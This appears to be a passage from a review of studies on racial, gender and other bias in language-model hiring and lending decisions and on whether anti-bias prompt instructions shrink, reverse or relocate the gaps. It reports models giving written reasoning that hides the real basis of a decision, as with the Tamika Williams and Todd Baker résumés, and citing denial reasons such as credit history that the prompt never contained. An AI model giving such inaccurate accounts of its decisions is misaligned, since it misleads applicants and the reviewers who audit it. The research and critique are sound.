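| Gemma 3 12B | +12.6 | +9.9 | +7.2 | +11.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | +4.5 | +4.1 | +4.1 | +2.8 |
| Mistral Small 24B | +14.4 | +4.1 | +14.9 | +13.0 |

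All 28 gaps favour Black candidates. No instruction produced the smallest gap in every model. GPT-4o's gap was smallest with the legal reminder, Mistral Small's with the emphatic warning and Gemini's with the instruction about hidden assumptions. The instructions also changed how many candidates each model accepted. Claude Sonnet 4 accepted 59% of candidates with the legal reminder and 82% with the instruction about hidden assumptions.

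An employer who tested only the legal reminder on GPT-4o might conclude that the Meta details were harmless. But each comparison uses only about 220 to 240 applications per group, so some of the differences between instructions are probably due to chance. The study also had no condition without an anti-bias instruction, so it can't show whether the instructions made the gaps smaller or larger.

### Does selectivity itself create bias?

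The selectivity rule increased the race gap in all three models in the table of steps. This could mean that competition makes models more biased, or only that the rule made them stricter, which can widen a gap in acceptance rates by bringing more applicants close to the cut-off.

The published rates allow a rough test of whether the rule changed only the cut-off for accepting applicants. The test assumes that each model compares a hidden score with a cut-off, and that the scores are normally distributed with the same spread in both groups. Without the rule, GPT-4o accepted 77.9% of White and 81.8% of Black applicants, which puts the groups' average scores 0.77 and 0.91 standard deviations above the cut-off. If the rule changed only the cut-off, this difference of 0.14 would stay the same. At the new acceptance rate of 20%, it would produce a gap of 3.8 percentage points, compared with the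 observed gap of 4.6.

| Model | Acceptance rate | Gap without the rule | Gap expected from stricter cut-off | Observed gap with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84% → 62% | 2.7 | 4.3 | 7.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87% → 47% | 0.2 | 0.3 | 7.2 |
| GPT-4o | 80% → 20% | 3.8 | 3.8 | 4.6 |

A stricter cut-off is enough to explain GPT-4o's result. It could explain about a third of the increase in Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it explains almost none of the increase in Gemini. The expected gaps are uncertain because they depend on the gaps without the rule, which are small and imprecisely measured. But even if Gemini's true gap without the rule were 2 points, the expected gap would be only 3.8 points.

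The same calculation for the Meta details gives expected gaps of 1.7 points for Claude Sonnet 4, 0.6 for Gemini and 1.4 for GPT-4o. The observed gaps were between 6.6 and 8.9, so the company text probably did more than make the models stricter.

Even where the cut-off can't explain the result, selectivity may not be the cause. The rule also mentioned a "top-tier tech company" and "exceptional combinations" of skills, which could have changed how the models judged each candidate. The models also couldn't apply the rule as written, because they received one application at a time and couldn't identify the top 10%. They accepted between 20% and 62% of candidates.

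The most useful additional data would be the probability of "yes" for each application, or a numerical score, with and without the rule. If the rule only moved the cut-off, the gap in scores would stay the same, and the decisions that changed with the name would mostly involve borderline candidates. If the rule changed how the model judged people, the gap would grow.

The researchers could also test several levels of strictness, such as the top 50%, 25% and 10%. If only the cut-off moved, the gap should peak when the model accepts about half of the applicants. They could also lower acceptance without mentioning competition, for instance by using weaker résumés. If two prompts with the same acceptance rate had clearly different gaps, the cut-off alone could not explain the difference.

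At a strict cut-off, the ratio between groups' acceptance rates matters as well as the gap. When the prompt included both the instruction about hidden assumptions and the selectivity rule, GPT-4o accepted 12.6% of Black applicants and 6.3% of White applicants. The gap was only 6.3 points, but Black applicants were accepted at twice the rate of White applicants.

### What the models' reasoning left out

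Karvonen and Marks also checked whether the models' written reasoning revealed the bias. They searched the explanations for keywords and had GPT-4o review them in the conditions with significant gaps. They found no explanation that mentioned race or gender.

They then looked more closely at Claude Sonnet 4, which can write out longer reasoning before it answers. With the Meta details and a milder selectivity rule, it accepted Black and female candidates 10 to 11 percentage points more often than White and male candidates. For 63 résumés, the decision changed when the name changed, and the reasoning never mentioned race or gender in these cases.

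In one example, the model accepted a candidate named Tamika Williams and rejected one named Todd Baker with the same résumé. Both explanations noted about 20 years of experience, a background in the military or government, and a poorly formatted résumé. The explanation for Williams described the skills as transferable and the experience as enough to outweigh the concerns, while the one for Baker gave the same background and formatting as reasons to reject him.

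Some of the 63 decisions may have changed by chance, and running identical applications twice would show how many. But random variation is unlikely to favour the same groups so consistently. A reviewer who read only the explanation for Baker's rejection would find it plausible. To see the inconsistency, the reviewer would also need the explanation for the matching application, which an employer would not have for a real candidate.

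## Telling the model not to discriminate

An employer who finds a gap between groups can add a sentence telling the model not to discriminate. Karvonen and Marks found gaps in realistic hiring prompts despite such instructions, but they did not run the same prompts without the instructions for comparison. Three other studies compared prompts with and without an instruction, and all three found that it can shrink a gap. However, they used models from 2023 and early 2024, and the results depended on the instruction's wording and the characteristic tested.

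### Six kinds of instruction

The table sorts anti-bias instructions by what they request, with invented wording for the billing clerk job.

| Request | Example | What the model still has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Be fair | "Judge every applicant without bias." | What counts as bias |
| Obey a named law | "Comply with Title VII of the Civil Rights Act." | What the law requires and whom it covers |
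| Ignore a named attribute | "Do not let gender affect the score." | How to treat details that hint at gender |
| Use only listed criteria | "Score only accuracy, experience and clear writing." | Whether unpaid experience counts, for example |
| Check your assumptions | "Before scoring, look for stereotypes in your reasoning." | What to do after finding one |
| Promote diversity | "Support our goal of a more diverse workforce." | Which groups to favour, and by how much |

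An instruction to ignore gender and an instruction to promote diversity can require different scores. Suppose the same application gets 74 under the name Laura Bennett and 71 under Daniel Bennett. If the model was told to ignore gender, the 3-point gap is an error, because both versions should get the same score. If most of the hospital group's billing clerks are men, an instruction to promote diversity could justify that gap or a larger one. The employer has to decide which result counts as success before testing the instruction.

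The two requests also differ for facts related to gender. If Laura took two years off to care for a child, ignoring gender means the break lowers her score as much as it would lower Daniel's. Promoting equity could mean disregarding the break, because more women than men take such breaks.

The same model can disadvantage a group in one decision and favor it in another. Cook and Kazinnik (2025), in *Social Group Bias in AI Finance*, gave Mistral 7B only a loan applicant's race, sex and credit score. At credit scores below 600, the model generally set higher interest rates for Black men than for white men, but it was also more likely to approve loans for Black men. An instruction to ignore race should shrink both differences, while an instruction to help disadvantaged groups could shrink the difference in rates but widen the one in approvals.

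Published instructions often combine several requests. The diversity sentence in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* included both an appeal to diversity, equity and inclusion and a request to evaluate everyone fairly. Glazko (2024) tested a broader intervention, comparing ordinary ChatGPT with a custom version built on principles of diversity and disability justice.

### Two early tests

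In *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (2023), Tamkin, Askell and colleagues tested Claude 2.0, made by their employer, Anthropic. They had a language model write 70 yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a small business loan, grant parole or make a job offer, in which "yes" was always the better outcome for the person. Pairing each decision with every combination of nine ages, three genders and five racial groups gave 9,450 prompts. In another version of the prompts, names and pronouns signalled race and gender.

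For each prompt, the researchers recorded the probability of "yes" and converted it to log odds, the natural logarithm of the probability of "yes" divided by the probability of "no". A group's discrimination score is its log odds minus those for a 60-year-old white man. If he had a 50% chance of a "yes", a score of +1 would mean a 73% chance for the other group.

Without an instruction not to discriminate, Claude 2.0 favoured women, non-binary people and all four non-white groups, and it disadvantaged people over 60. The effects of race and non-binary gender were smaller when the model had to infer them from names.

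The researchers then added different instructions to the prompts. Two of them worked especially well:

- "Illegal to discriminate" told the model that demographic characteristics must not influence the decision. It warned of legal consequences for discriminating either for or against historically disadvantaged groups.
- "Ignore demographics" told the model that considering protected characteristics was illegal. It asked the model to imagine a version of the profile without them.

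With either instruction, the average discrimination score was about 0.15, which would raise a 50% chance of a "yes" to 54%. Both instructions mention the law and tell the model to ignore certain attributes, so the test can't show which part mattered.

The answers under these two instructions correlated at about 0.92 with the original answers. Tamkin and colleagues used this to check that the instructions had not distorted the decisions. However, a correlation doesn't measure shifts in the average, so the gap could have closed because women's chances fell, men's rose, or both.

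Rewriting the question in an emotional style increased the discrimination scores and rewriting it as a formal bulleted list reduced them, although the same groups stayed ahead. The average score varied about as much between writing styles as between instructions.

Veldanda, Grob and colleagues (2023), in *Are Emily and Greg Still More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, asked GPT-3.5, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude whether résumés suited a job category. They used 334 real résumés from information technology, teaching and construction, each under four names signalling race and gender. They found no significant race or gender gap, so an instruction not to discriminate by race or gender had little to correct. But when they added a sentence about parental leave, pregnancy or support for a political party, Claude accepted pregnant women and women returning from maternity leave less often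 and favoured Democrats over Republicans.

In an appendix, they repeated the test on Bard and Claude with an equal-opportunity-employer statement in the prompt. The paper doesn't give the statement's wording. The table shows the size of Claude's gaps in acceptance rates, in percentage points, without and with the statement.

| Comparison | Information technology | Teaching | Construction |
|---|---|---|---|
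| Pregnant or not | 31.1 → 3.4 | 39.1 → 12.9 | 33.1 → 14.2 |
| Maternity leave or not | 18.0 → 8.7 | 24.4 → 25.6 | 20.1 → 31.6 |
| Democrat or Republican | 21.9 → 41.8 | 16.3 → 20.4 | 14.4 → 16.0 |

The statement greatly reduced the pregnancy gap but not the political one, which nearly doubled in information technology. This is possibly because American employment law covers pregnancy, while only some jurisdictions protect political affiliation. The maternity-leave gap halved in one field and grew by more than half in another. In Bard, where the gaps were already much smaller, the pregnancy gap grew by 1 to 2 points in all three fields.

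Veldanda and colleagues reported only the gaps between groups for the prompts with the statement, so their results don't show whether Claude also became more lenient or stricter overall.

### "Use no bias" in mortgage decisions

The mortgage experiment by Bowen and colleagues tested the instruction to "use no bias" on GPT-4 Turbo and showed both effects. The model decided whether to approve each loan and chose an interest rate between 3% and 10%. The prompt listed facts from a real 2022 application, such as income, debts, loan amount and property value, along with an assigned race and a credit score of 640, 715 or 790. The instruction came directly before each question.

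The regression in the August 2025 version of the paper has the same interaction term as before, plus terms for the credit score:

outcome = loan intercept + b₁ × Black + b₂ × New + b₃ × (Black × New) + b₄ × Credit + b₅ × (Credit × New) + error

"New" again marks the prompt with the instruction, and "Credit" is the credit score in standard deviations from its average. Under the baseline prompt, Black applicants' approval rate was 8.5 percentage points lower than white applicants' (b₁ = −0.085). The instruction raised white applicants' rate by 0.2 points (b₂) and Black applicants' rate by 8.8 points (b₂ + b₃ = 0.2 + 8.6). The new gap is +0.1 points (b₁ + b₃), which is not significantly different from zero.

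The researchers also tried an instruction that named laws: "Make sure you comply with the Fair Lending Act and ECOA". ECOA is the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, which forbids discrimination in lending. The table shows the effects of both instructions, with approvals in percentage points and each gap as Black minus white.

| | Approvals, "no bias" | Approvals, named laws | Interest rate, "no bias" | Interest rate, named laws |
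|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change for white applicants | +0.2 (not significant) | −4.2 | −0.107 | +0.179 |
| Change for Black applicants | +8.8 | +1.9 | −0.321 | +0.075 |
| Average shift | +4.5 | −1.2 | −0.214 | +0.127 |
| Gap without instruction | −8.5 | −8.5 | +0.352 | +0.352 |
| Gap with instruction | +0.1 (not significant) | −2.4 | +0.138 | +0.248 |
| Gap change | +8.6 | +6.1 | −0.214 | −0.104 |

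Both instructions narrowed the gaps between Black and white applicants in approvals and interest rates, but they moved the averages in opposite directions. "Use no bias" closed the approval gap almost entirely by approving more Black applicants, and it lowered interest rates for both groups. With the instruction that named laws, about two-thirds of the narrowing in approvals came from rejecting more white applicants. Interest rates rose for both groups, and the gap narrowed only because white applicants' rates rose more. In an audit that reported only gaps, the second instruction would look like a weaker version of the first, although Black applicants were charged higher rates with it than with no instruction.

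The average shift also matters to the lender. "Use no bias" lowered the model's average interest rate by 0.214 points, from 4.55% to about 4.34%. On the average American mortgage of $334,000 in the 2022 data, that means about $715 less interest in the first year. Even without the instruction, the model's average rate was already below the 4.98% that real lenders charged on the same sample, though this comparison is rough because the model saw invented credit scores.

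The instruction that named laws may have had a weaker effect because of its wording. *The Fair Lending Model* (2026) lists four laws as the basis of American fair-lending regulation, and none is called the Fair Lending Act. Bowen and colleagues suggest another possible reason, that the legal phrasing is further removed from the decision itself. Neither explains why the decisions were stricter. The model may have associated legal compliance with caution, but the experiment didn't test this.

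### Larger effects at low credit scores

The approval and interest-rate gaps and the effect of the "use no bias" instruction were all largest for applicants with low credit scores. The table shows the gaps the published regression predicts at each credit score.

| Credit score | Approval gap, baseline | Approval gap, "no bias" | Rate gap, baseline | Rate gap, "no bias" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 640 | −14.4 | about 0 | +0.49 | +0.18 |
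| 715 | −8.5 | about 0 | +0.35 | +0.14 |
| 790 | −2.6 | about 0 | +0.21 | +0.10 |

A lender that tested the instruction only on applicants with excellent credit would have found little approval gap to remove.

The instruction also changed how much credit scores mattered. Among white applicants, a credit score 61 points higher lowered the interest rate by 0.63 percentage points under the baseline prompt and by 0.58 with "use no bias". The change is small, but it affects a legitimate criterion in a group that the baseline prompt had not disadvantaged. A lender that wants interest rates to reflect risk would have to check that the new rates still do.

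### Leniency cannot explain the closed gap

GPT-4 Turbo approved about 96% of white applicants and 87% of Black applicants under the baseline prompt. When one group's approval rate is near 100%, a more lenient model can narrow the gap simply because that rate has little room to rise.

The figures for white applicants are evidence against this explanation. Under the same assumptions as in the earlier test of the selectivity rule, a cut-off low enough to raise Black applicants' approval rate from 87% to 96% would also raise white applicants' rate from 96% to about 99%, but their rate rose by only 0.2 points. The instruction that named laws moved the two groups' approval rates in opposite directions, which a change in the cut-off can't do. Both instructions must have changed how the model used race.

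The size of the baseline gap was less stable. Bowen and colleagues ran their main experiments in April 2024. When they repeated the baseline experiment three months later, again at temperature zero, the approval gap was 13.5 points instead of 8.5, and the interest-rate gap was 0.44 points instead of 0.35. They did not report repeating the instruction test, so it is unclear whether the same sentence would have closed the larger gap. Because the baseline can change over time, evaluators should run the old and new prompts at the same time. Comparing the July baseline with April's "use no bias" results would have overstated the instruction's effect.

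### Why the instruction might have worked

Three features of the mortgage experiment may have made the instruction effective. None has been isolated by an experiment, so they are hypotheses.

The prompt stated race explicitly, in a line such as "Race: Black", so the model could easily tell what to disregard. Names and cities are harder to disregard because they carry other information too. In separate experiments without the instruction, Black-associated names lowered approval rates by 1.3 points and raised interest rates by 0.10 points. Naming the city with the largest share of Black residents in a state, instead of the one with the smallest, raised interest rates by 0.06 points. Repeating these experiments with "use no bias" would show whether the instruction works on indirect signals.

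The mortgage application had only twelve lines, the answer was two numbers, and the instruction came right before each question. The same instruction might have less influence in a hiring prompt with a long résumé and a company description. An evaluator could test this by adding neutral text to the mortgage application or by moving the instruction to the beginning.

The text used to train such models also almost certainly includes American lending laws and many discussions of them. When the researchers asked GPT-4 Turbo whether it would discriminate in evaluating loan applications, it answered that it relies on objective criteria. Its baseline recommendations did not follow the rule against discrimination, so the instruction may have worked as a reminder. But if the instruction worked mainly because the law was in the training text, an instruction that named ECOA should have worked at least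 as well as one that didn't.

Claude 3 Opus's responses provide some evidence that models associate race in a loan application with a legal rule. The model gave a usable answer for nearly all white applicants but only 74% of Black applicants, even though the researchers tried each request up to ten times. When they allowed longer replies, these often included objections to the mention of race and references to fair-lending laws. The prompts had no anti-bias instruction, and adding one could make such refusals more common.

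### Whether the bias is gone or only hidden

Cook and Kazinnik argue that an instruction such as "use no bias" may mask bias without removing it. They compare the instruction to asking a supplier for goods labelled "defect-free" without inspecting the factory. They base this concern on their examination of the internal activity of open models from 2024, in which social bias appeared deeply embedded.

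For an applicant, the decision matters more than the model's internal activity. If matched applications get the same outcome under the prompt the lender uses, the instruction has removed that difference in treatment. But the model may still contain the association that produced the original gap, so a lender that adds a paragraph about its risk policy, or starts including applicants' names, can't assume the instruction will still work.

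Switching models could also change the effect of an instruction not to discriminate, which might correct too little or too much in the new model. Without an instruction, all eight models that Bowen and colleagues examined set higher interest rates for Black applicants, but the gap ranged from 0.07 percentage points in Llama 3 8B to 0.47 in a 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo. In slides for a January 2026 conference, they still reported results with the instruction only for GPT-4 Turbo.

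Gao and colleagues found that in hiring, many newer models have no clear gap or favour Black and female applicants. The mortgage results can't predict what "use no bias" would do in hiring, because GPT-4 Turbo may have read it as a request to ignore race or as a request to treat Black applicants better, and both would have narrowed its gap. In a model that already favours Black applicants, the first interpretation would narrow the gap and the second would widen it. The instructions that worked on Claude 2.0 did reduce advantages for non-white people, but the more explicit of them prohibited discrimination in favour of disadvantaged groups. Testing "use no bias" on a model that favours Black applicants, alongside a version that prohibits favouring either group, would show which interpretation the model follows.

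## Checking whether the instruction creates new disparities

In the mortgage test by Bowen and colleagues, the instruction "use no bias" closed GPT-4 Turbo's approval gap between Black and white applicants. In other tests, anti-bias instructions left the gap unchanged, widened it, or shifted it to a comparison the evaluator might not have checked.

The table shows five possible outcomes for the billing clerk prompt. Before the instruction, women average 3 points more than men.

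| Outcome | Example with the instruction | Comparison that proves it |
|---|---|---|
| The old gap remains | Women are still 3 points ahead | The new gap is clearly different from zero, and the data rule out a meaningful increase |
| The gap grows | Women are 6 points ahead | The gap change has the same sign as the old gap, and its confidence interval excludes zero |
| The gap reverses | Men are 3 points ahead | The old and new gaps have opposite signs, and both confidence intervals exclude zero |
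| The gap moves to another group | Women and men score the same, but applicants over 50 now score 4 points lower than younger ones | The gap change for age, measured on matched pairs that differ only in age |
| The gap moves to another output | Women and men score the same, but the model now recommends lower pay for women | The gap change in pay, measured on the same applications under both prompts |

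Only the last four are new disparities. If the old gap remains, the instruction has failed but done no further harm. A gap that appears where there was none counts as growth.

Identifying any of the four outcomes requires results from both prompts, because an age gap under the new prompt may have existed under the old one too. A significant change in the gap doesn't prove that the gap reversed, since a change of −3 points only brings a gap of +3 to zero. Several outcomes can occur together, so the evaluator should choose in advance which groups and outputs to check.

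### Neighbourhoods in mortgage applications

*Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) tested how anti-bias instructions affect both decisions and the stated reasons for them. The study used real mortgage applications from 2023 that lenders in five American states had denied. The prompt gave the percentage of minority residents in the neighbourhood as a proxy for the applicant's race, which it never mentioned.

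Each application had two versions. One kept the real neighbourhood, where at least half the residents were Black, at least half were Hispanic, or at least 30% were Asian. The other placed the same applicant in a neighbourhood of the same metropolitan area that was at least 70% White. The applicant's income, loan amount, debts and loan size relative to property value stayed the same. Average neighbourhood income differed slightly between versions, which could account for a small part of any gap. This produced 8,373 matched pairs.

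The researchers tested four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. One of them, Llama-Open-Finance-8B, is a version of Llama 3.1 with extra training on finance. Each model decided whether to approve or deny every application under four prompts, for a total of 267,936 evaluations:

- The baseline had no anti-bias instruction.
- The soft instruction asked for fair and unbiased decisions that comply with the Equal Credit Opportunity Act.
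- The explicit instruction told the model to use only the application's financial characteristics. It said that the neighbourhood's population must not influence the decision or the reasons.
- The role instruction made the model a fair-lending compliance examiner and described any influence of neighbourhood demographics as illegal.

The table shows the gap in denial rates in percentage points. A positive gap means the model denied the version from the minority neighbourhood more often.

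| Prompt | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-Open-Finance-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 12.0 | 4.1 | 8.8 | 0.6 |
| Soft instruction | 10.3 | 6.8 | 9.2 | 0.7 |
| Explicit instruction | 5.6 | 4.6 | 8.2 | 0.1 |
| Role instruction | 14.1 | 3.8 | 9.7 | 1.8 |

All 16 gaps disadvantage minority neighbourhoods, so no instruction reversed the average gap in decisions. The explicit instruction did best, narrowing the gap in three models and more than halving it in Llama-3.1-8B. The soft and role instructions each widened it in three of the four models.

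These figures are averages over 15 combinations of state and racial group. The researchers did not publish the separate denial gaps under each instruction, so readers can't check whether an instruction moved the gap from one group to another, for instance from Black to Asian neighbourhoods.

### Did the instructions amplify the gap?

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that anti-bias prompting sometimes amplifies disparities. The gap grew in seven of the twelve comparisons with the baseline, but by less than 1 point in four of those seven. A claim of amplification requires testing whether the gap changed between prompts, but the researchers instead tested whether each gap differed from zero under each prompt.

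The small increases are especially uncertain because the average gives all 15 combinations equal weight, even though one contains only 44 pairs and another 57. Changing one decision in the smallest combination moves a model's average by 0.15 points. Weighting all pairs equally instead would lower Qwen's baseline gap from 4.1 to about 3.5 points, a larger change than three of the seven increases.

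A rough margin of error helps separate the larger changes from the rest. If a model treats the two versions of an application differently in 10% of pairs, and the results under the two prompts are independent, the 95% margin of error for a change in the gap is about 1.6 points. At 20% of pairs, the margin is about 2.3 points.

By this estimate, there is good evidence for Qwen's 2.7-point increase under the soft instruction and Llama-3.1-8B's 6.4-point decrease under the explicit one. The evidence for Llama-3.1-8B's 2.1-point increase under the role instruction is borderline, and the other increases could be due to chance. The true margins of error may be narrower because the same applications appear under both prompts.

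Agarwal and colleagues report overall denial rates only for the baseline, so the average shift is unknown. The earlier cut-off calculation for the selectivity rule gives some idea of how much strictness alone could have changed the gaps.

Under the baseline, Qwen denied an average of 70.8% of the minority-neighbourhood versions and 66.7% of the White-neighbourhood versions. If the soft instruction had only moved Qwen's cut-off, the gap could have reached at most 4.6 points, when the model denied about half of all applications. The observed gap was 6.8 points, so the instruction probably changed how Qwen used the neighbourhood data.

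The improvement in Llama-3.1-8B is harder to interpret. A change in the cut-off could produce the whole drop from 12.0 to 5.6 points if the model denied about 90% of applications, or only about 10%. The published figures don't rule out such an extreme shift.

The study's limits affect how far these results apply elsewhere:

- **Denied applications only.** The gap may be different among stronger applicants, whom lenders would approve.
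- **Missing credit data.** The prompt had no credit score, savings or employment history, so the models may have relied more on the neighbourhood than they would with a full application.
- **An unfamiliar chat format.** The researchers used one fixed format for all four models instead of the format each model had learned in training. This can change how much attention a model pays to the system instruction, which is where the anti-bias wording was.
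- **Small models.** A lender is more likely to use a larger commercial model, and the researchers tested none.

The chat format matters most for the question of amplification because it could change the effect of the instructions. Repeating the test with each model's own format would show whether it does.

### New gaps in the reasons for denial

When a model denied an application, it also chose from nine standard reasons, such as the applicant's debts, credit history or "Other". Agarwal and colleagues compared the reasons in pairs where the model had denied both versions.

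Mistral-7B's results show why this check is useful. Its baseline denial rates were nearly equal, but it gave an average of 3.47 reasons for applicants in Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, compared with 2.56 when the same applicants were placed in White neighbourhoods. It cited "Other" for 51.3% of applicants when they were in Hispanic neighbourhoods and 7.7% when they were in White ones.

The table counts the combinations of state and racial group in which a model cited "Other" significantly more often for the minority-neighbourhood version. The maximum is 15 per model. The last row adds up the same count for all nine reasons, with a maximum of 540.

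| | Baseline | Soft | Explicit | Role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Llama-Open-Finance-8B | 0 | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| Mistral-7B | 11 | 13 | 6 | 7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8 | 15 | 9 | 14 |
| "Other", all models | 20 | 35 | 15 | 29 |
| All nine reasons, all models | 98 | 79 | 42 | 43 |

The total number of disparities across all nine reasons fell under every instruction. Disparities involving "Other", the vaguest reason, fell under the explicit instruction but rose under the soft and role instructions, so the overall decrease under those two came from the specific reasons.

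Qwen changed the most. Under the baseline, it tended to give more reasons for minority neighbourhoods, significantly so in 8 of 15 combinations. Under the soft instruction, it gave significantly fewer reasons for them in 8 combinations. For Black neighbourhoods in Illinois, the gap in the use of "Other" grew from 14.9 points (61.1% against 46.2%) to 26.4 points (68.1% against 41.7%).

Under the baseline, Llama-3.1-8B cited collateral, the property that secures the loan, more often for minority neighbourhoods in 13 combinations. All three instructions removed that disparity, but a new one appeared in how often the model cited credit history, in 8 combinations under the soft instruction, 10 under the explicit one and 7 under the role instruction. The prompt contained no information about anyone's credit history.

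Vague reasons and false reasons can both harm an applicant. Someone who learns that their debts are too high can pay some off, or dispute the figure if it is wrong. An applicant told only "Other" has nothing to fix or dispute, and an auditor can't check that reason against the application. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires lenders to state the specific, principal reasons for a denial. A false reason is specific but misleading, since an applicant could spend months improving a credit record that the model was never given.

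The counts are weaker evidence than they look, because a combination can become significant after a tiny change, and Agarwal and colleagues did not test the change in reasons between prompts. The prompt also changes which pairs a model denies in both versions, so part of the shift may come from comparing different applicants. A better test would use only pairs that the model denied in both versions under both prompts, and report how much the gap changed for each reason.

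### Growing gaps in other tests

Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, found much larger increases in Gemma 2B, a very small Google model. They invented applicants for jobs and university places and gave each set of qualifications names that signalled an Asian, Black, Latino or White person. The model answered yes or no.

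The bias score is the standard deviation of the four decisions for each set of qualifications, averaged over all sets and multiplied by 100. It is 0 if the model always treats the four versions alike, and 50 if it always accepts two and rejects two. The table shows Gemma's results, with acceptance rates calculated from the published changes.

| Added instruction | Hiring: bias score | Hiring: accepted | Admissions: bias score | Admissions: accepted |
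|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.55 | 64% | 13.54 | 55% |
| Do not discriminate | 20.34 | 44% | 19.60 | 30% |
| Do not discriminate, it is illegal and unethical | 20.63 | 28% | 23.07 | 42% |
| It is very important that demographics do not influence the decision | 0.00 | 0% | 5.49 | 4% |
| We do not support affirmative action | 0.00 | 0% | 0.00 | 0% |

In hiring, the plain instruction not to discriminate raised the share of qualification sets with unequal decisions from under 20% to over 40%. The drop in the acceptance rate from 64% to 44% can't explain this, because both rates are fairly close to one half and so leave similar room for close decisions. A legal warning was among the most effective instructions that Tamkin and colleagues tried on Claude 2.0, so the same approach can reduce disparities in one model and increase them in another.

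The last two instructions brought Gemma's hiring bias score to zero only because the model rejected everyone. In admissions, LLaMA 3.2 3B accepted everyone or nearly everyone with five of the six instructions that Nguyen and Tan tested, and its bias score fell from 14.20 to below 1. An evaluator who looked only at the bias score would choose one of these prompts, even though they are useless for selecting candidates.

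The bias score has no sign, so a higher score doesn't show which group gained. It also counts differences between individual names, so some of the increase may have nothing to do with race.

Results for newer models are more encouraging. In *RupeeBias*, Nair, Talaviya and colleagues (2026) asked nine models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, what salary an Indian computer science graduate should expect. The prompts varied the graduate's caste, religion, region, gender, disability or type of home town, and were in English or Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English.

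The researchers added "Please ensure your response is fair and unbiased" to the system instruction. The average difference between matched answers fell in 15 of the 18 combinations of model and language. The largest drop in English was in the Indian model Sarvam 105B, from 46.8% to 34.9%. The difference grew for GLM 5.1 in both English and Hinglish, and negligibly for DeepSeek V3.2 in English.

Nair and colleagues studied salary estimates for people asking about themselves, not an employer's scores. They also averaged the size of the differences and ignored their direction, so a reversed difference could look like an improvement.

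### Little direct evidence of reversal

The clearest reversal in a decision task comes from an early Anthropic study, *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (Ganguli, Askell and colleagues, 2023). The researchers asked research models of different sizes whether a law professor should admit a student to a course. The prompt gave the student's race, sex, entrance test score and grades. The researchers changed only the race and compared the probability of "yes".

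Without an anti-bias instruction, a model with 52 billion parameters was about 15 percentage points less likely to admit Black students than white students. When the prompt included a request for recommendations that were fair and "in no way based on the race or gender of the student", the model was about 5 points more likely to admit Black students. A model with 175 billion parameters went from 3 points against Black students to 7 points in their favour when the prompt included both this instruction and a request to reason about fairness first.

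The instruction told the models to ignore race, but they responded as if it had asked them to help Black students.

The result also depended on how much the model had been trained on human feedback (people's judgments of its answers). With the instruction alone, the 175-billion-parameter model was 15 points less likely to admit Black students early in this training, treated both groups equally after about 600 steps, and was 10 points more likely to admit Black students after 1,000. A model update could therefore reverse a gap even if an employer keeps the same prompt.

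Ganguli and colleagues used one wording of the instruction and did not systematically test others. Their models are now several generations old, and little comparable evidence exists for current models or for numerical scores. Some tests of newer models included no anti-bias instruction, and the salary test by Nair and colleagues couldn't detect a reversal.

Over-correction is a practical concern because many current models already favour the groups that an anti-bias instruction might be meant to protect. In *White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models* (Chupilkin, 2026), 18 models rated loan, job and rental applications from 0 to 100. The prompts stated each applicant's gender, race, age, citizenship and education, and had no anti-bias instruction. Women scored 0.37 to 0.72 points higher than men on average, and Black applicants scored 0.94 to 1.62 points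 higher than White applicants.

The starting gap can favour different groups in different tasks, even within the same model. Claude Sonnet 5 rated Black applicants lower than White applicants for credit but higher for jobs and housing. Llama-3.1-8B denied more mortgages in minority neighbourhoods, yet Gao and colleagues found that it favoured Black applicants in hiring. The two Llama tests used different signals of race as well as different tasks. An evaluator therefore needs to measure the size and direction of the gap in the task where the employer or lender will use the prompt.

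### Gaps that move between groups

An instruction can help one group and harm another because it names only some characteristics, or because the model applies it unevenly. In the résumé test by Veldanda and colleagues, for example, an equal-opportunity statement greatly reduced Claude's pregnancy gap in information technology but nearly doubled its political gap.

Rotar, Rampisela and Maistro (2026), in *Can Fairness Be Prompted?*, found a similar pattern in job recommendations. They asked three small open models to suggest jobs based on 300 people's past applications. The prompt referred to each person with the words "this user", a pronoun, or a phrase that hinted at age, such as "a college student" or "a senior citizen".

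The researchers measured how much each list overlapped with the one for "this user", then took the difference between the groups with the highest and lowest overlap. The table shows this difference for age and gender; lower values mean more equal treatment. The role prompt described an unbiased recommender that does not discriminate by gender, age or other sensitive attributes. In the reflection prompt, they asked the model to consider possible biases and avoid favouring any group.

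| Model | Disparity | No instruction | Role prompt | Reflection prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | Age | 0.571 | 0.366 | 0.467 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Gender | 0.061 | 0.167 | 0.173 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Age | 0.504 | 0.337 | 0.139 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Gender | 0.077 | 0.158 | 0.121 |
| Mistral 7B | Age | 0.354 | 0.370 | 0.286 |
| Mistral 7B | Gender | 0.106 | 0.158 | 0.129 |

In five of the six comparisons, the disparity fell for age and rose for gender. An audit that covered only age would have missed the increase. But the age disparities were much larger at the start, so in most cases they fell by more than the gender disparities rose. The researchers did not report confidence intervals. Also, a different list of jobs isn't necessarily a worse one.

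In a parallel test with news recommendations, a third prompt named the characteristic to avoid, such as gender. When this prompt also referred to the user as "her", the models recommended more stories about women, including women's sports. Naming gender seems to have made the models more responsive to it. Scoring prompts that name a characteristic could have the same effect, but this experiment didn't test them.

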